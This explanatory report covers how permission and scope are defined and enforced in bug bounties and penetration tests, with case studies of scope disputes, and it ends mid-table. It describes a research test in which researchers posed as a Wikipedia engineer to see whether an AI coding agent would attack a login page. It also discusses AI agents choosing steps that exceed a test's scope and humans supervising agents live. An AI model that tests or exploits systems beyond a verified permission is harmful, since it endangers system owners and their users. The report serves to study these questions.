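# What bug bounty scope disputes teach about verifying authorized use of AI hacking assistance

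## What makes a hacking test authorized?

Organizations find weaknesses in their computer systems partly by asking people to attack them. A security tester looks for a flaw, shows that it works and reports it, so that the owner can repair it before a criminal finds it. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, the US standards agency's handbook for this work, describes penetration testers as using the same methods and tools as real attackers. A test differs from a break-in because it is authorized, meaning that someone with authority over the system has given permission to test it. Each permission has a scope, which defines the systems, techniques, times and data it covers. Testers now also ask AI models for help, and the companies that provide those models must decide whether to give it, though they can see very little of the permission.

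*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers posed as a security engineer at Wikipedia. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test the login process on a staging site (a copy for trying out changes) and report any vulnerabilities. The agent declined, saying it could not verify that the user worked for Wikipedia or that Wikipedia had agreed to the test. Jones and colleagues judge the refusal appropriate because the engineer was invented, but a real engineer could have sent the same request.

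Suppose the user goes further and asks the model to find a flaw in the login page and prove it by getting in without a password. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer would help both defenders and attackers. If the user is an employee whose manager approved the test, it is ordinary work. If the user is a consultant whose contract ended on Friday, or covers only the staging copy and not the live site, the same act may be a crime, depending on the country's computer crime law. If the user is a stranger, authorization depends largely on whether the site's operator has published an offer to let outsiders look for flaws. The conversation includes these facts only if the user mentions them, and the user may be lying.

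When an organization's incident response team notices an intrusion during a test, the traffic alone may not be enough to tell whether the testers or a real attacker caused it. NIST therefore recommends that the test plan list the IP addresses the testers will use, and that testers log their actions, so that administrators can tell the two apart.

### The parties and what each of them knows

The system owner is the company, agency or person that runs the target and can agree to a test. Within an organization, only a handful of people may know what it agreed to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on large banks and other financial firms, restricts knowledge of a planned or current test to a small control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the supervising authority,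 with rare exceptions. The firm's own defenders learn of the test afterwards. If someone called the security desk during such a test to ask whether it was authorized, the staff would probably say no, honestly but wrongly.

The tester knows who is asking and what the client signed, but it is harder for an outsider to tell whether the client had the right to sign. NIST still makes external testers responsible for ensuring that they have proper authority and for keeping a signed copy of the plan.

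Independent researchers often reach owners through a bounty platform, a company that hosts the owners' offers and passes on researchers' reports. The platform knows the published rules and who has registered, but it does not grant permission to test. Under the terms in HackerOne (2017), which applied until May 2020, any contract over a program's rules was between the customer and the researcher, and the platform was not a party to it. The terms in HackerOne (2023) say that neither researchers nor customers are HackerOne's agents, and HackerOne (2026) still defines a researcher as an independent third party.

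Many targets run on machines rented from a hosting company, which may have its own rules about testing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without asking first. It forbids them to test AWS's own services or infrastructure outside their accounts, and it wants a request in advance for some other exercises, including red team exercises, simulated phishing and malware tests. AWS used to be stricter. In an older blog post, it told customers to get permission even for penetration tests, which it called "often indistinguishable from real attacks", so that it would not respond to them as attacks. A host knows which account rents a machine but may not know that a test is taking place.

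The AI provider sees the conversation, the account behind it and, when the model runs commands itself as an agent, the results of those commands. Jones and colleagues conclude that AI agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization". Some providers learn more about certain customers by vetting them for a trusted access program, which relaxes the safeguards on cybersecurity requests. Approval is a judgment about the customer. OpenAI tells approved users of its program, Daybreak, that access does not authorize them to test anything. It says they still need to own the target or have explicit permission, and that they are responsible for staying within scope.

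### Kinds of test and kinds of permission

How much any of these parties could find out depends on the kind of test. *Improving Vulnerability Identification, Management, and Remediation* (Vought, 2020), a White House budget office memo for US federal agencies, compares disclosure policies, bug bounties and penetration tests by visibility, incentives and scope. The table below builds on that comparison and adds red team exercises.

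| Kind of test | Who gives permission | To whom | How specifically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | The owner, in a public notice | Anyone who follows the policy | Generally broad, with some methods ruled out |
| Public bug bounty program | The owner, in public rules that offer rewards | Anyone who follows the rules | Slightly narrower, typically key systems |
| Private bug bounty program | The owner, by invitation | Invited researchers | A particular part of the owner's systems |
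| Penetration test | The client, by contract | A particular team | Particular systems, methods and hours |
| Red team exercise | Senior management, sometimes with a regulator | A particular team, usually in secret from the defenders | Agreed goals and attack scenarios across an organization |

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published way to report flaws, usually without payment, and often with permission to look for them. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for other federal agencies, includes a promise to treat research as authorized if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to comply with the policy. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* on the government site get.gov has nearly the same wording. The promise extends to the general public, and CISA requires agencies to accept anonymous reports, so there is no list of permitted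 testers, and permission depends on what the researcher does. Vought defines good-faith research as access that follows the agency's policy, by a researcher who also reports any flaws found. Whether research was in good faith therefore depends partly on what the researcher does afterward.

A bug bounty program adds payment to a standing offer of this sort. Many programs include a safe harbor, in which the organization promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, and often to treat that research as authorized. HackerOne considers a safe harbor a necessary first step for any disclosure or bounty program. Its *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text for its customers, protects only people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The protection therefore depends on purpose as well as method,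 and purpose is about the hardest thing for an outsider to check.

In a bug bounty program, "out of scope" can mean that the owner does not permit a test or only that the owner will not pay for the result. Both meanings can apply under one policy. Under CISA's model wording, any service the policy does not list is excluded, and researchers are not authorized to test it. An agency that also runs a bounty may add that only some of the listed systems qualify for payment. A researcher who tests one of the other listed systems has permission but will not be paid.

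A penetration test is a contracted attempt to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Each agreed test, called an engagement, covers particular systems for a particular owner over a particular period. Its written conditions, the rules of engagement, cover methods, hours, contacts, data handling and when to stop. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, these rules are set before the test starts and give the team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. They can cover acts that the organization's own policies normally prohibit, such as attacks meant to compromise a system, so without them the testers would be breaking the client's rules. Vought uses identical words for the scope of a private bounty and that of a standard penetration test, but the relationship differs because a penetration tester works under a contract and a bounty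 researcher answers an invitation.

NIST defines a red team exercise as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organization's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. The European Commission says ordinary penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation, whereas a red team tests a whole firm's people, processes and technology. The financial exercises under its regulation include at least twelve weeks of active attack on live systems. The firm's management body and the supervising authority both approve the scope document, and later changes to the target systems need the agreement of the control team's leader and the authority's test managers. This permission is unusually well documented, but an outsider would find it almost impossible to discover.

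### Four questions behind one permission

Whether the login request is legitimate depends on who the tester is, whether the permission exists, whether the person who gave it had authority over the target, and whether it covers this particular action. People tend to use the word "authorized" for all four, which causes trouble because a good answer to one question is little help in answering the others.

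Verifying a user's identity is not enough to show that a test is authorized. A passport check might establish that the user is a security engineer at a well-known firm, but that engineer might still be probing a competitor's website, or their own employer's without approval. Identity is almost irrelevant under a disclosure policy open to all, but it is decisive in a penetration test, where having a copy of the contract doesn't authorize anyone outside the contracted team.

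A permission is easy to confirm when the owner has published it on a web page, but harder to confirm when it is in a contract kept in two companies' files. For the people a tester meets on the job, NIST suggests a memorandum of one or two pages, which testers call an authorization letter. It describes the permitted activities and names a contact in the client's security group. The letter helps only if the reader can confirm that it is genuine and that the contact exists.

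A genuine authorization letter can come from someone who had no right to permit testing of the target. NIST notes that if part of an organization's systems sits on another company's network, that network's owner must usually consent in writing too. CISA tells agencies to confirm that their outside vendors allow testing, and to leave a vendor's system out of the policy if they cannot get that permission. GitHub treats research within its own bounty policy as authorized, but warns researchers that it cannot authorize research on behalf of anyone else. Many websites use a specialist identity company to handle logins, so a flaw on a website's login page may be in software that the website's owner does not control.

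The word "prove" in the request matters when judging whether the permission covers the action. CISA's template lets a researcher use an exploit only as far as necessary to confirm that a flaw exists. It forbids taking data, setting up lasting access or moving on to other systems, and it requires the researcher to stop and notify the agency on encountering sensitive data. Under rules like these, getting into one's own test account would probably count as confirmation, but reading a stranger's messages would not. The researcher also could not phish an employee for a password or overload the login server until it failed, even though the server is listed as in scope. The other three questions can be answered once for a whole engagement, but whether the permission covers the action has to be checked again for nearly every command.

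### Tool supplier or participant

An AI provider is in some respects like any company that sells security tools. Such companies do not usually investigate each customer's target. The *General Terms and Conditions* of Rapid7, a security software company, for instance, have customers warrant that they hold the appropriate authorizations for whatever they scan or test. This is an attestation, a statement that the customer is answerable for and the supplier does not check. A model that explains how a common type of login flaw works is doing much the same thing as a manual, and its provider may know no more about the user's plans than a manual's publisher knows about the reader's.

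The comparison weakens as the model makes more of the decisions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes older tools such as Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits, as passive instruments of the operator's intent. With an agent, the user states a goal and the model picks the steps, which may differ between runs. A user who asks for proof of a login flaw may not have decided whether the agent should stop at the login screen or open a customer's record. If the agent opens the record, the model made the choice that took the test beyond its scope.

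A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can also continue to monitor, log and restrict what customers do, as Happe and colleagues point out, whereas someone who publishes a model for others to download gives up most of that control. People who run agents against real networks have tended to supervise them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an experiment on a university's network, a researcher watched every session live and could end it at once if an agent strayed beyond the approved systems, for example into those of a vendor or cloud provider. The researchers saw no participant do this.

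Responsibility for the result is less clear with an AI model than it was with a scanner. Happe and colleagues start from the principal-agent relation, in which a user who delegates a task remains responsible for its foreseeable consequences. They compare this with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of distributed responsibility, which by default holds everyone who causally contributed to an outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended. They are reluctant to blame a tool's maker for harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, such as harm from a later, more capable model that gets around safeguards that once worked. A user who lies about having permission to test the login page is responsible under either view, but the two views differ on how much responsibility the company whose model broke in also bears.

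## How is the scope of a test written down and enforced?

A bounty researcher usually learns the limits of a test from a web page, while a penetration tester learns them from a contract and its attached documents. The two cover many of the same subjects, but setting limits through a web page is harder because its readers are strangers who may start testing without speaking to the system's owner.

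### The parts of a bounty policy

Intigriti, a Belgian bug bounty platform, runs a program for its own systems as well as its customers'. As of July 2026, its policy begins with payments, which depend on the severity of the flaw and the tier of the affected asset (a website, app or other thing the program covers). In tier 2, a low-severity flaw earns €50 to €500 and an exceptional one earns €13,337. In tier 4, low- and medium-severity flaws earn nothing, although researchers may look for them.

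The asset list comes next. One entry, `*.pwn.intigriti.rocks`, is a wildcard that covers every address ending in `.pwn.intigriti.rocks`, so Intigriti doesn't have to list each server, and new ones come into scope automatically. The list then excludes more than a dozen assets, including other Intigriti domains and everything under `intercom.io`, which belongs to a supplier. Intigriti also excludes its pages on HubSpot, a marketing service, by listing some of their web paths, but that list ends in an ellipsis, so the researcher has to guess the rest.

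Companies on HackerOne fill in a similar form. HackerOne's *Asset Types* lists domains, wildcards, IP address ranges, phone apps, source code and AI models, among others. One of its sample wildcards, `www.amazon.*`, matches addresses with any ending, and the pattern doesn't show whether one company owns every matching site. HackerOne does not validate entries for source code, downloadable programs, hardware or the catch-all "Other", so companies can name those however they like.

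The table separates the rules that Intigriti stores in fixed fields from the rules a researcher has to find by reading. The last two rules come from Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct*, which applies to every program on the platform.

| Part of the policy | Intigriti's rule | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | `*.pwn.intigriti.rocks` and three other entries | Data field |
| Excluded assets | `*.intigriti.io`, the HubSpot pages and others | Data field, sometimes holding free text |
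| Rate limit | At most 10 requests a second | Data field |
| Identification | A username sent with each request | Data field |
| Excluded flaw types | Missing cookie flags, visible version numbers and many more | Prose list |
| Banned techniques | Denial of service, social engineering, physical intrusion | The same prose list |
| Personal data | See as little as possible and download none | Prose, in the code of conduct |
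| After getting in | Stop and report | Prose, in the code of conduct |

The tester's software puts the username in a request header, a line of text added to each web request. Intigriti tells customers in its *Rules of Engagement & Testing requirements* that such headers help them clean up logs, respond to incidents and notice testing outside the scope. But a header is weak evidence of permission because anybody can send one, as SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, pointed out when it found bug bounty headers in traffic to its honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers). It advised defenders to treat those requests like any others.

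The rules on what researchers may do after getting in are the hardest to turn into fields. Intigriti tells researchers to stop once they reach an admin panel, internal network or file system, though they may suggest further steps or ask permission to continue. A researcher who finds a list of users must not load more pages of it, and should describe the data in the report instead of copying it. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 limits exploitation to proving the flaw, as CISA's template does. Anthropic also requires researchers to report any data they access by accident and keep none of it.

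Passwords that researchers find during testing raise a similar problem. HackerOne states in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that researchers cannot use exposed credentials to increase their scope. They must first report the credentials and then ask whether they may test what those credentials open. HackerOne considers it unsafe testing to try a password, even just to prove that it works.

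Companies can also contradict themselves when they write the scope in prose. Intigriti tells researchers that its test environment will let them "play around without any restrictions", but the same page contains the rate limit and the ban on denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. A sensible person would take the remark as a welcome and obey the limits.

A researcher also needs to know which version of a policy applies. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved its vulnerability disclosure program into its bounty program, and HackerOne's history shows three versions of the old program's page in under three minutes. The old policy excluded systems run by third parties, even those under an Anthropic domain, so a researcher could not identify the excluded systems by address alone. Anthropic applies the policy in force at the time of disclosure to flaws disclosed before an update,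 so a researcher who saves a copy of the rules also needs a record of its date.

### What studies of program rules found

Companies once wrote these policies with almost no common structure. For *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) read the rules of the 111 public programs on HackerOne in January 2016, other than HackerOne's own. They went statement by statement, revising their categories along the way, and ended up with twelve: permitted areas, excluded areas, eligible flaws, ineligible flaws, advice on useful work, prohibited actions, legal clauses, restrictions on who may take part, submission rules, disclosure rules, rewards, and general statements about the company.

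Laszka and colleagues could also get a detailed history for 77 of the programs. The rules of those 77 averaged 481 words and ranged from 72 to 1,744. They were rather hard to read, averaging 39.6 on the Flesch scale, where a score near 100 suits a ten-year-old and 30 or below typically calls for a college degree. Eighteen sets of rules scored below 30. Only 10 of the 111 programs covered all three subjects that the researchers treated as signs of a well-developed program: duplicate reports, legal action and public disclosure.

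They then asked whether programs with better rules had resolved more flaws. In the simplest statistical model, which covered 54 programs, every extra hundred words in the rules was associated with about 18 more resolved flaws. That figure halved when they controlled for the average bounty, the program's age and the website's popularity, and fell almost to zero when they added the contents of the rules. In that last model, programs with a clause on public disclosure had resolved about 60 more flaws than programs without one, and those with a clause on duplicates about 47 more, though the evidence for duplicates was weaker.

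So the length of the rules probably had little effect on productivity by itself. Laszka and colleagues suggest that long rules may reflect more effort by the company, or a larger scope with more flaws to find, but 54 programs are too few to tell which explanation is right. They also had no data on private programs or rival platforms. Their findings cover HackerOne's early years and concern productivity, not whether researchers stayed within the limits.

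One of their criticisms no longer applies. HackerOne's guidelines used to instruct researchers to review a program's policy before submitting a report, by which time a careless test could already have done damage. In the current version of its *Code of Conduct*, HackerOne tells them to review the policy before engaging with a program.

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) lists scope and a legal safe harbor among the factors bug hunters said they consider when choosing a program. It also lists standardized rules as a useful platform feature, meaning that the platform sets a common way to describe scope, rewards and severity. Forms like Intigriti's and HackerOne's partly do this.

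### Two meanings of "out of scope"

Laszka and colleagues put ineligible flaws and prohibited actions in separate categories. Companies often combine them in one list labeled "out of scope", so the reader has to work out whether an item is prohibited or only ineligible for a reward.

Bounty platforms use "out of scope" in both senses. HackenProof's *Out-of-Scope Bugs* defines such bugs as issues that a program does not accept "for triage, reward, or remediation" (triage is the first sorting of reports). This definition covers how a report is handled, but not whether the researcher was allowed to look for the bug. Intigriti's code of conduct does address permission, warning that anyone who tests an out-of-scope asset without the company's explicit permission may face legal complaints, even with the best intentions.

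HackerOne's form comes close to separating permission from payment. According to HackerOne's *Defining Scope*, a company sets one switch for whether researchers can submit reports about an asset and another for whether it pays for them. If submissions are on and bounties are off, testing is permitted but unpaid. If submissions are off, HackerOne shows researchers a red warning and blocks the report. Neither switch directly records whether people may test the asset. HackerOne describes scope as the assets a company wants hackers to work on, which naturally suggests that a blocked asset is off limits, but the company may only have wanted to stop receiving reports about it.

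Lists of flaw types cause more confusion. Intigriti's policy puts both denial of service attacks and missing cookie flags out of scope. A cookie flag is a setting that protects the small file a website uses to remember a visitor, and anyone who visits the site normally can see when it is missing. Reporting a missing flag wastes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a denial of service attack could stop the business from working.

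Anthropic's bounty policy lists social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and denial of service among the findings "excluded from rewards". Further down, in its research guidelines, Anthropic forbids both. A researcher who read only the list would think they risked nothing worse than an unpaid report. HackerOne's published record of the policy has a separate data field for scope exclusions, but it is empty, and the exclusions appear only in the text.

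HackerOne mixes the meanings across its whole platform. Its help index, *Scope & Standards*, describes the Core Ineligible Findings as a ready-made list of ineligible findings, which sounds like a matter of payment. But its code of conduct refers to the same list for hazardous tests that researchers must never attempt unless a program explicitly authorizes them.

GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* avoids the problem by describing one set of acts as both "never allowed" and ineligible for reward. Researchers still have to read the details, because GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* makes denial of service flaws eligible if they are in the application itself, such as a request that ties up the software. It refers researchers to rules for investigating these flaws responsibly. The term "denial of service" can describe something one company pays for and another forbids.

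Companies may also pay for findings on assets they have excluded. Intigriti offers up to €50 for a subdomain takeover on an out-of-scope asset, provided that the researcher goes no further than the takeover. In a subdomain takeover, a researcher claims an abandoned address under the company's domain. Intigriti's policy is to reject takeover reports if the researcher has not taken over the address. Under a strict reading, Intigriti therefore pays a small reward for an act on an asset that it tells people not to test in its code of conduct.

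John Jackson, a security consultant, argues that companies should pay for serious findings even when they are out of scope. In a book excerpt published by TechTarget as *How to determine out-of-scope bug bounty assets*, he imagines a researcher who strays onto an excluded asset and gets into an administrator's account. Jackson would pay, since a criminal could have done far more damage by the same route. Program managers object that this encourages people to attack excluded assets for money. Their objection is strong where "out of scope" means that testing isn't permitted, but it has little force where the term means only that the company hadn't planned to pay.

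### Harbour Shop, a worked example

Suppose Harbour Shop, an invented online retailer, publishes this policy:

> **In scope:** `*.harbourshop.example`. We pay €100 to €5,000, depending on severity.
>
> **Out of scope:** `pay.harbourshop.example` (our payment company runs it, and you must not test it); `blog.harbourshop.example`; missing cookie flags; denial of service.
>
> **Limits:** Send at most 5 requests a second. Put your username in the header `X-Harbour-Researcher`.
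>
> **Conduct:** Use only accounts you created. Do not trick our staff or customers. Go no further than you need to prove a flaw. If you see another person's data, stop and report it within 24 hours.

Six things a researcher might do turn out as follows.

| Action | Permitted? | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Create two customer accounts on the main site and try to open one account's order from the other | Yes | Yes, if it works |
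| Report that the main site's login cookie lacks a security flag | Yes | No |
| Run a scanner against the main site at 50 requests a second | No | Probably not |
| Send the main site one specially written search that might freeze the server | Unclear | No |
| Look for flaws in the blog | Unclear | No |
| After a flaw reveals a page of customers' addresses, load the next page to see how many there are | No | Perhaps for the flaw, but not for the extra page |

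The search request is well under the rate limit and might reveal a serious flaw. Harbour Shop lists denial of service as out of scope right after missing cookie flags, so a researcher can't tell from the list whether the shop just won't pay for such reports or also forbids tests that risk freezing the site. The request could stop real customers from buying things, so the researcher should ask first.

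The blog matches the wildcard, but Harbour Shop excludes it without giving a reason. The safer reading is that researchers may not test the blog at all, which is how Intigriti's code of conduct would treat the exclusion. Someone might instead infer that testing the blog is allowed but unpaid, because Harbour Shop explicitly forbids testing the payment site and doesn't say the same about the blog. A researcher who follows the safer reading misses only a test that would have earned no money.

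With the customers' addresses, one click takes the same person from permitted to unpermitted conduct. The temptation arises because Harbour Shop pays by severity, and a flaw that exposes 10,000 customers looks worse than one that exposes 20. Intigriti tries to remove that incentive by promising to consider the maximum impact in its own analysis, so the researcher doesn't need to demonstrate it. Harbour Shop could do the same, and could also replace its "out of scope" list with two columns, one for what people may test and one for what it will pay for.

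### How platforms enforce the rules

Most enforcement comes after the test. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a manual for the software company's security staff, engineers decide whether a report is out of scope while validating it, after the researcher has done the work. A published rate limit may not physically stop researchers from exceeding it. In May 2024, a company with a program on Intigriti posted a notice, Intigriti's *Note on Heavy scanning* (2024), asking researchers to stop scans that were overloading its systems and keep to the five requests a second in its program description.

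The mildest response to an out-of-scope report is to close it without payment. How a program closes a report can affect the researcher's reputation on the platform, and HackerOne forbids researchers from pressing for a different status to protect their reputation. Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* allows researchers to submit an out-of-scope flaw for evaluation if they believe it is serious. If the customer rejects it, Bugcrowd marks it "Not Applicable" so that it does not count against the researcher.

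Bugcrowd gives researchers points for misconduct. They get one point for testing outside the scope, and also for repeatedly submitting out-of-scope issues or ignoring a program's instructions. One point brings a coaching message, two a warning, three a final warning, four a temporary suspension and five or more a ban. Accessing an account or system without the account holder's explicit permission adds four points at once. One- and two-point incidents normally lapse after 12 months, while those worth four or five never do. A banned researcher can ask for a review after a year.

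HackerOne sets escalating penalties for each kind of offense. For unsafe testing or degrading a service, a researcher gets an educational message, then three warnings, then a 12-month ban, and a permanent ban only at the sixth offense. Someone who submits large numbers of poor or unverified reports, including by misusing AI tools, gets a final warning at the first offense and a permanent ban at the third. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the developer of a testing tool, dates the penalties for AI misuse to May 2026. Under these rules, submitting many bad reports leads to a ban after fewer offenses than endangering a company's systems does. However, HackerOne calls the penalties a floor and reserves the right to escalate or reduce them, so a dangerous test could still bring an immediate ban. Warnings expire after 12 months.

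Intigriti leaves more to the judgment of a board of experts, which considers whether the violation was deliberate, what harm it did and whether the researcher had done it before. The board can warn researchers or restrict their invitations, payments or access to the platform. Researchers can appeal every 30 days, and independent experts from the University of Leuven can decide the appeal if needed. While an account is under a platform restriction, its holder has "no permission to use ethical hacking techniques" against assets in any program's scope. Two people could therefore run the same test under the same public policy when only one of them has permission, and an outsider could not tell which one by reading the policy.

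HackerOne's *Banning Hackers* explains how a company can bar a researcher from submitting to its own program without waiting for the platform to act. A researcher who thinks a company has treated a report unfairly can ask HackerOne or Intigriti to mediate, though some of the best-known scope disputes went well beyond mediation. The three platforms' conduct rules give no figures for how many researchers they have warned or banned, so it is hard to judge how often the platforms apply their escalating penalties.

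### The documents behind a penetration test

In a penetration test, the client and the testers can settle unclear cases before testing starts. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) is an industry guide by experienced testers. Its section *Pre-engagement Interactions* uses "scope" only for what the team will test, and "rules of engagement" for how the team will test it. The guide recommends discussing the two in separate meetings because people confuse them.

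The statement of work specifies the job and the hours it requires. Under PTES, every project should have definite start and end dates, and both sides should sign a new statement before the testers do anything extra. This is partly because clients like to add tasks without paying for them. The signed statement also protects the testers in a dispute, where an undocumented phone request may be hard to prove. Before attacking anything, the testers should check that the client owns the addresses it supplied, in case one belongs to a hospital or a government agency.

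An appendix to NIST's handbook (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) provides a template for the rules of engagement. The template lists every tester and the key people at the client, where the testers will work from, and which tools they may use. It identifies the target systems and includes an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may test. It sets the hours when testing may take place, which could be in the evening if the target is a working site that is busy during the day. It also covers whether testers may install or change files, and how they must clean up afterwards.

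NIST considers the section on incidents critical. In it, the client and testers agree in advance when to halt testing, what to do if a test damages the network or a real attacker appears, and how to resume. PTES adds a list of emergency contacts with two ways of reaching each person at any hour. The list should preferably include all the testers and their manager, two technical contacts at the client and at each target organization, and one senior person at the client. A bug bounty researcher who breaks something outside business hours may have only a report form for contacting the company.

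Two further documents show that the client agreed to the test. One is called the Permission to Test in PTES. It states the scope and warns that testing may make systems unstable, and the client must sign it before testing begins. The other is the authorization letter. If a test includes physical security, NIST says the team should have a signed form to show to guards or the police.

A contract can also permit a tester to go further than most bounty researchers may. PTES suggests asking the client whether a team that has broken into a machine should look for more weaknesses there, try to gain full control, or try to crack the stored passwords. Intigriti would have a researcher stop and report instead of doing any of these. The two are closer on sensitive data, where PTES advises testers to prove access with a screenshot of a database's structure or file permissions, without opening the records.

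Even detailed rules leave some things to judgment. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the US security firm Praetorian, limits the firm's password guessing across many company accounts to one attempt per account per hour. It also allows "low-volume" port scanning, which checks what services a machine offers. A tester and an administrator might disagree about what counts as low. Hosting companies add their own limits. Cloudflare's *Scans and penetration testing policy* lets customers test their own assets but limits scans to "a reasonable rate".

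Testers should also check that the guidance is up to date. PTES still tells them to get Amazon's approval before scanning machines on its cloud, a rule Amazon has since relaxed.

Enforcement depends on the contract and records. NIST wants at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management to sign the rules. If the testers keep a manual log, each entry should include the time, the tester's name, the source and target machines, the tool and the exact command. Afterward, the client can compare the log with the target list and test window. Recording the testers' keystrokes can also help show that they did not cause a fault.

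If Harbour Shop hired a penetration testing firm, it would have to put the blog on the target list or the exclude list and decide whether to allow the search request that might freeze the server. PTES tells testers to discuss denial of service before the engagement begins and, if the client wants it tested, to run the test on an identical copy that no customers depend on.

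## What were bug bounty scope disputes about?

Harbour Shop is invented, but companies and researchers have argued in public over similarly unclear rules, sometimes with lawyers involved. The best-known disputes were mostly about how far a tester could go after getting in, who could speak for the company, who deserved payment and when a researcher could publish. Few were about whether a particular server was listed as in scope. Both sides often gave their own accounts, which conflict on some of the most important points.

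### How far to go after getting in

SecurityWeek's *Facebook, Researcher Quarrel Over Instagram Hack* quotes Facebook's bounty policy from 2015. Facebook promised not to sue researchers or ask the police to investigate them if they gave it reasonable time to respond before publishing and made "a good faith effort to avoid privacy violations, destruction of data" and disruption of its service. The promise doesn't mention passwords or keys that a researcher might find while testing.

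Wesley Wineberg, a contract researcher for the security company Synack, heard from a friend about an Instagram server that anyone could reach from the internet. On October 21 he found that he could run his own commands on it. He used that access to get into a database of about 60 employee accounts and cracked a dozen passwords, including "changeme". According to the security news site Threatpost, he reported the server flaw that day and the employee accounts the next day. Facebook, which owns Instagram, paid him $2,500 for the server flaw. On October 28 it told him that his report on the weak passwords was outside the program's scope, and he said it gave no reason.

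The main dispute was over a key that Wineberg found in a file on the server. It belonged to Instagram's AWS account and let him list 82 "buckets" (AWS's storage containers) but open only one. That bucket contained another key, which opened all of them. He downloaded several buckets and said he then had nearly all of Instagram's secret keys, including those for its website and phone apps. He described this to Facebook in a further report on December 1.

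Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, argued that Wineberg had learned nothing useful by doing this. AWS keys are supposed to open AWS storage, so Stamos did not consider it a flaw that they did. In the statement quoted in Sophos' *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found Instagram's million dollar bug* (2015), he added that the program did not authorize "intentional exfiltration of data", meaning deliberately copying data out of a system. Wineberg told International Business Times, in *Instagram Security Flaw*, that his actions were lawful and within the program's requirements. He thought the storage arrangement was itself a weakness, because a key left on one server should not have given access to so much else.

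Wineberg had a valid point about the arrangement, and he probably couldn't have demonstrated it without trying the keys. But Facebook could presumably have checked what its own keys opened, and he didn't need to download the contents to show the problem. He had also asked Facebook whether he should try to move further into its internal network. By his account, Facebook put the server behind a firewall and never answered. The lack of an answer didn't amount to permission, but a ruling would have helped him.

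Facebook was not very consistent about which rule he had broken. It rejected his later findings citing user privacy, but then told SecurityWeek that he had taken "private, non-user data", and Stamos said there was no evidence that he had seen any user data. Facebook's objection to his taking company data is easier to defend as common sense than as a reading of the policy's promise, which mentioned privacy and damage but not company secrets.

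Stamos also phoned Synack's chief executive, believing Wineberg was working for the company. Synack said Wineberg had done the research in his own time. Wineberg said Stamos raised the possibility of involving Facebook's lawyers and the police. Stamos said he had wanted to keep lawyers out of it and had not threatened anyone with legal action. Wineberg deleted the data, and Facebook replaced the keys. Stamos conceded that his team had sorted the reports too slowly and said it would look at making the policies more explicit. HackerOne's current rule is that researchers report exposed credentials and ask before using them, which would have settled the main question in advance.

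The dispute between Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, and CertiK, a blockchain security firm, involved a clearer rule and much more money. Kraken had begun crediting customers' accounts before their deposits cleared, and a flaw in the change let someone start a deposit, leave it incomplete and keep the credit. Percoco (2024), a public thread by Kraken's chief security officer, gives the company's account. Kraken received a report on June 9, 2024, contained the flaw within 47 minutes, and then found that three accounts had already used the flaw. The holder of one, who claimed to be a security researcher, had created a credit of $4. Percoco considered that enough to prove the flaw and earn a large reward, but he said the researcher told two colleagues and the group withdrew nearly $3 million of Kraken's own funds.

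In a post about the incident, Kraken (2024) said it expects researchers to exploit only what is needed to prove a flaw, promptly return anything they take, and provide details such as the code they used. CertiK came forward as the firm involved and defended the size of its tests in answers that Coinlive's *CertiK responded to the recent dispute with Kraken on the X platform* reproduces. The firm said that it wanted to test the limits of Kraken's risk controls, and that it had moved nearly $3 million over five days without setting off an alarm or finding the upper limit.

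How much exploitation is "needed" depends on what the tester is trying to prove. Four dollars is enough to prove that the deposit system creates money, but not that someone could withdraw millions unnoticed, which is arguably the more alarming finding. CertiK's reasoning is coherent to that extent. But a red team would get senior management's agreement before testing whether an exchange's staff notice a large theft, and nobody at Kraken had agreed to such a test.

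CertiK also said it had not taken part in Kraken's bounty program or asked for a bounty. This doesn't help its case much, because even if the program's rules don't bind a firm outside it, the program's permission doesn't cover that firm either. Kraken's current policy, *Bug Bounty Program Overview*, describes research that follows the rules as authorized under US anti-hacking law and treats anyone who looks for bugs in Kraken's systems as having agreed to keep the findings confidential.

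The two companies then disputed repayment. Percoco said the researchers refused to return anything until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have done, and he called this extortion. CertiK said it had always promised to return the money. According to The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug and is transferring the funds back* (2024), CertiK accused Kraken's security team of threatening individual employees and demanding the wrong amounts within six hours without providing a repayment address. CertiK published both sets of figures.

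| Cryptocurrency | Returned by CertiK | Requested by Kraken, according to CertiK |
|---|---|---|
| Ether (ETH) | 734.19 | 475.56 |
| Tether (USDT), worth about $1 each | 29,001 | 907,400 |
| Monero (XMR) | 1,021.1 | 1,089.8 |
| MATIC | 0 | 155,818 |

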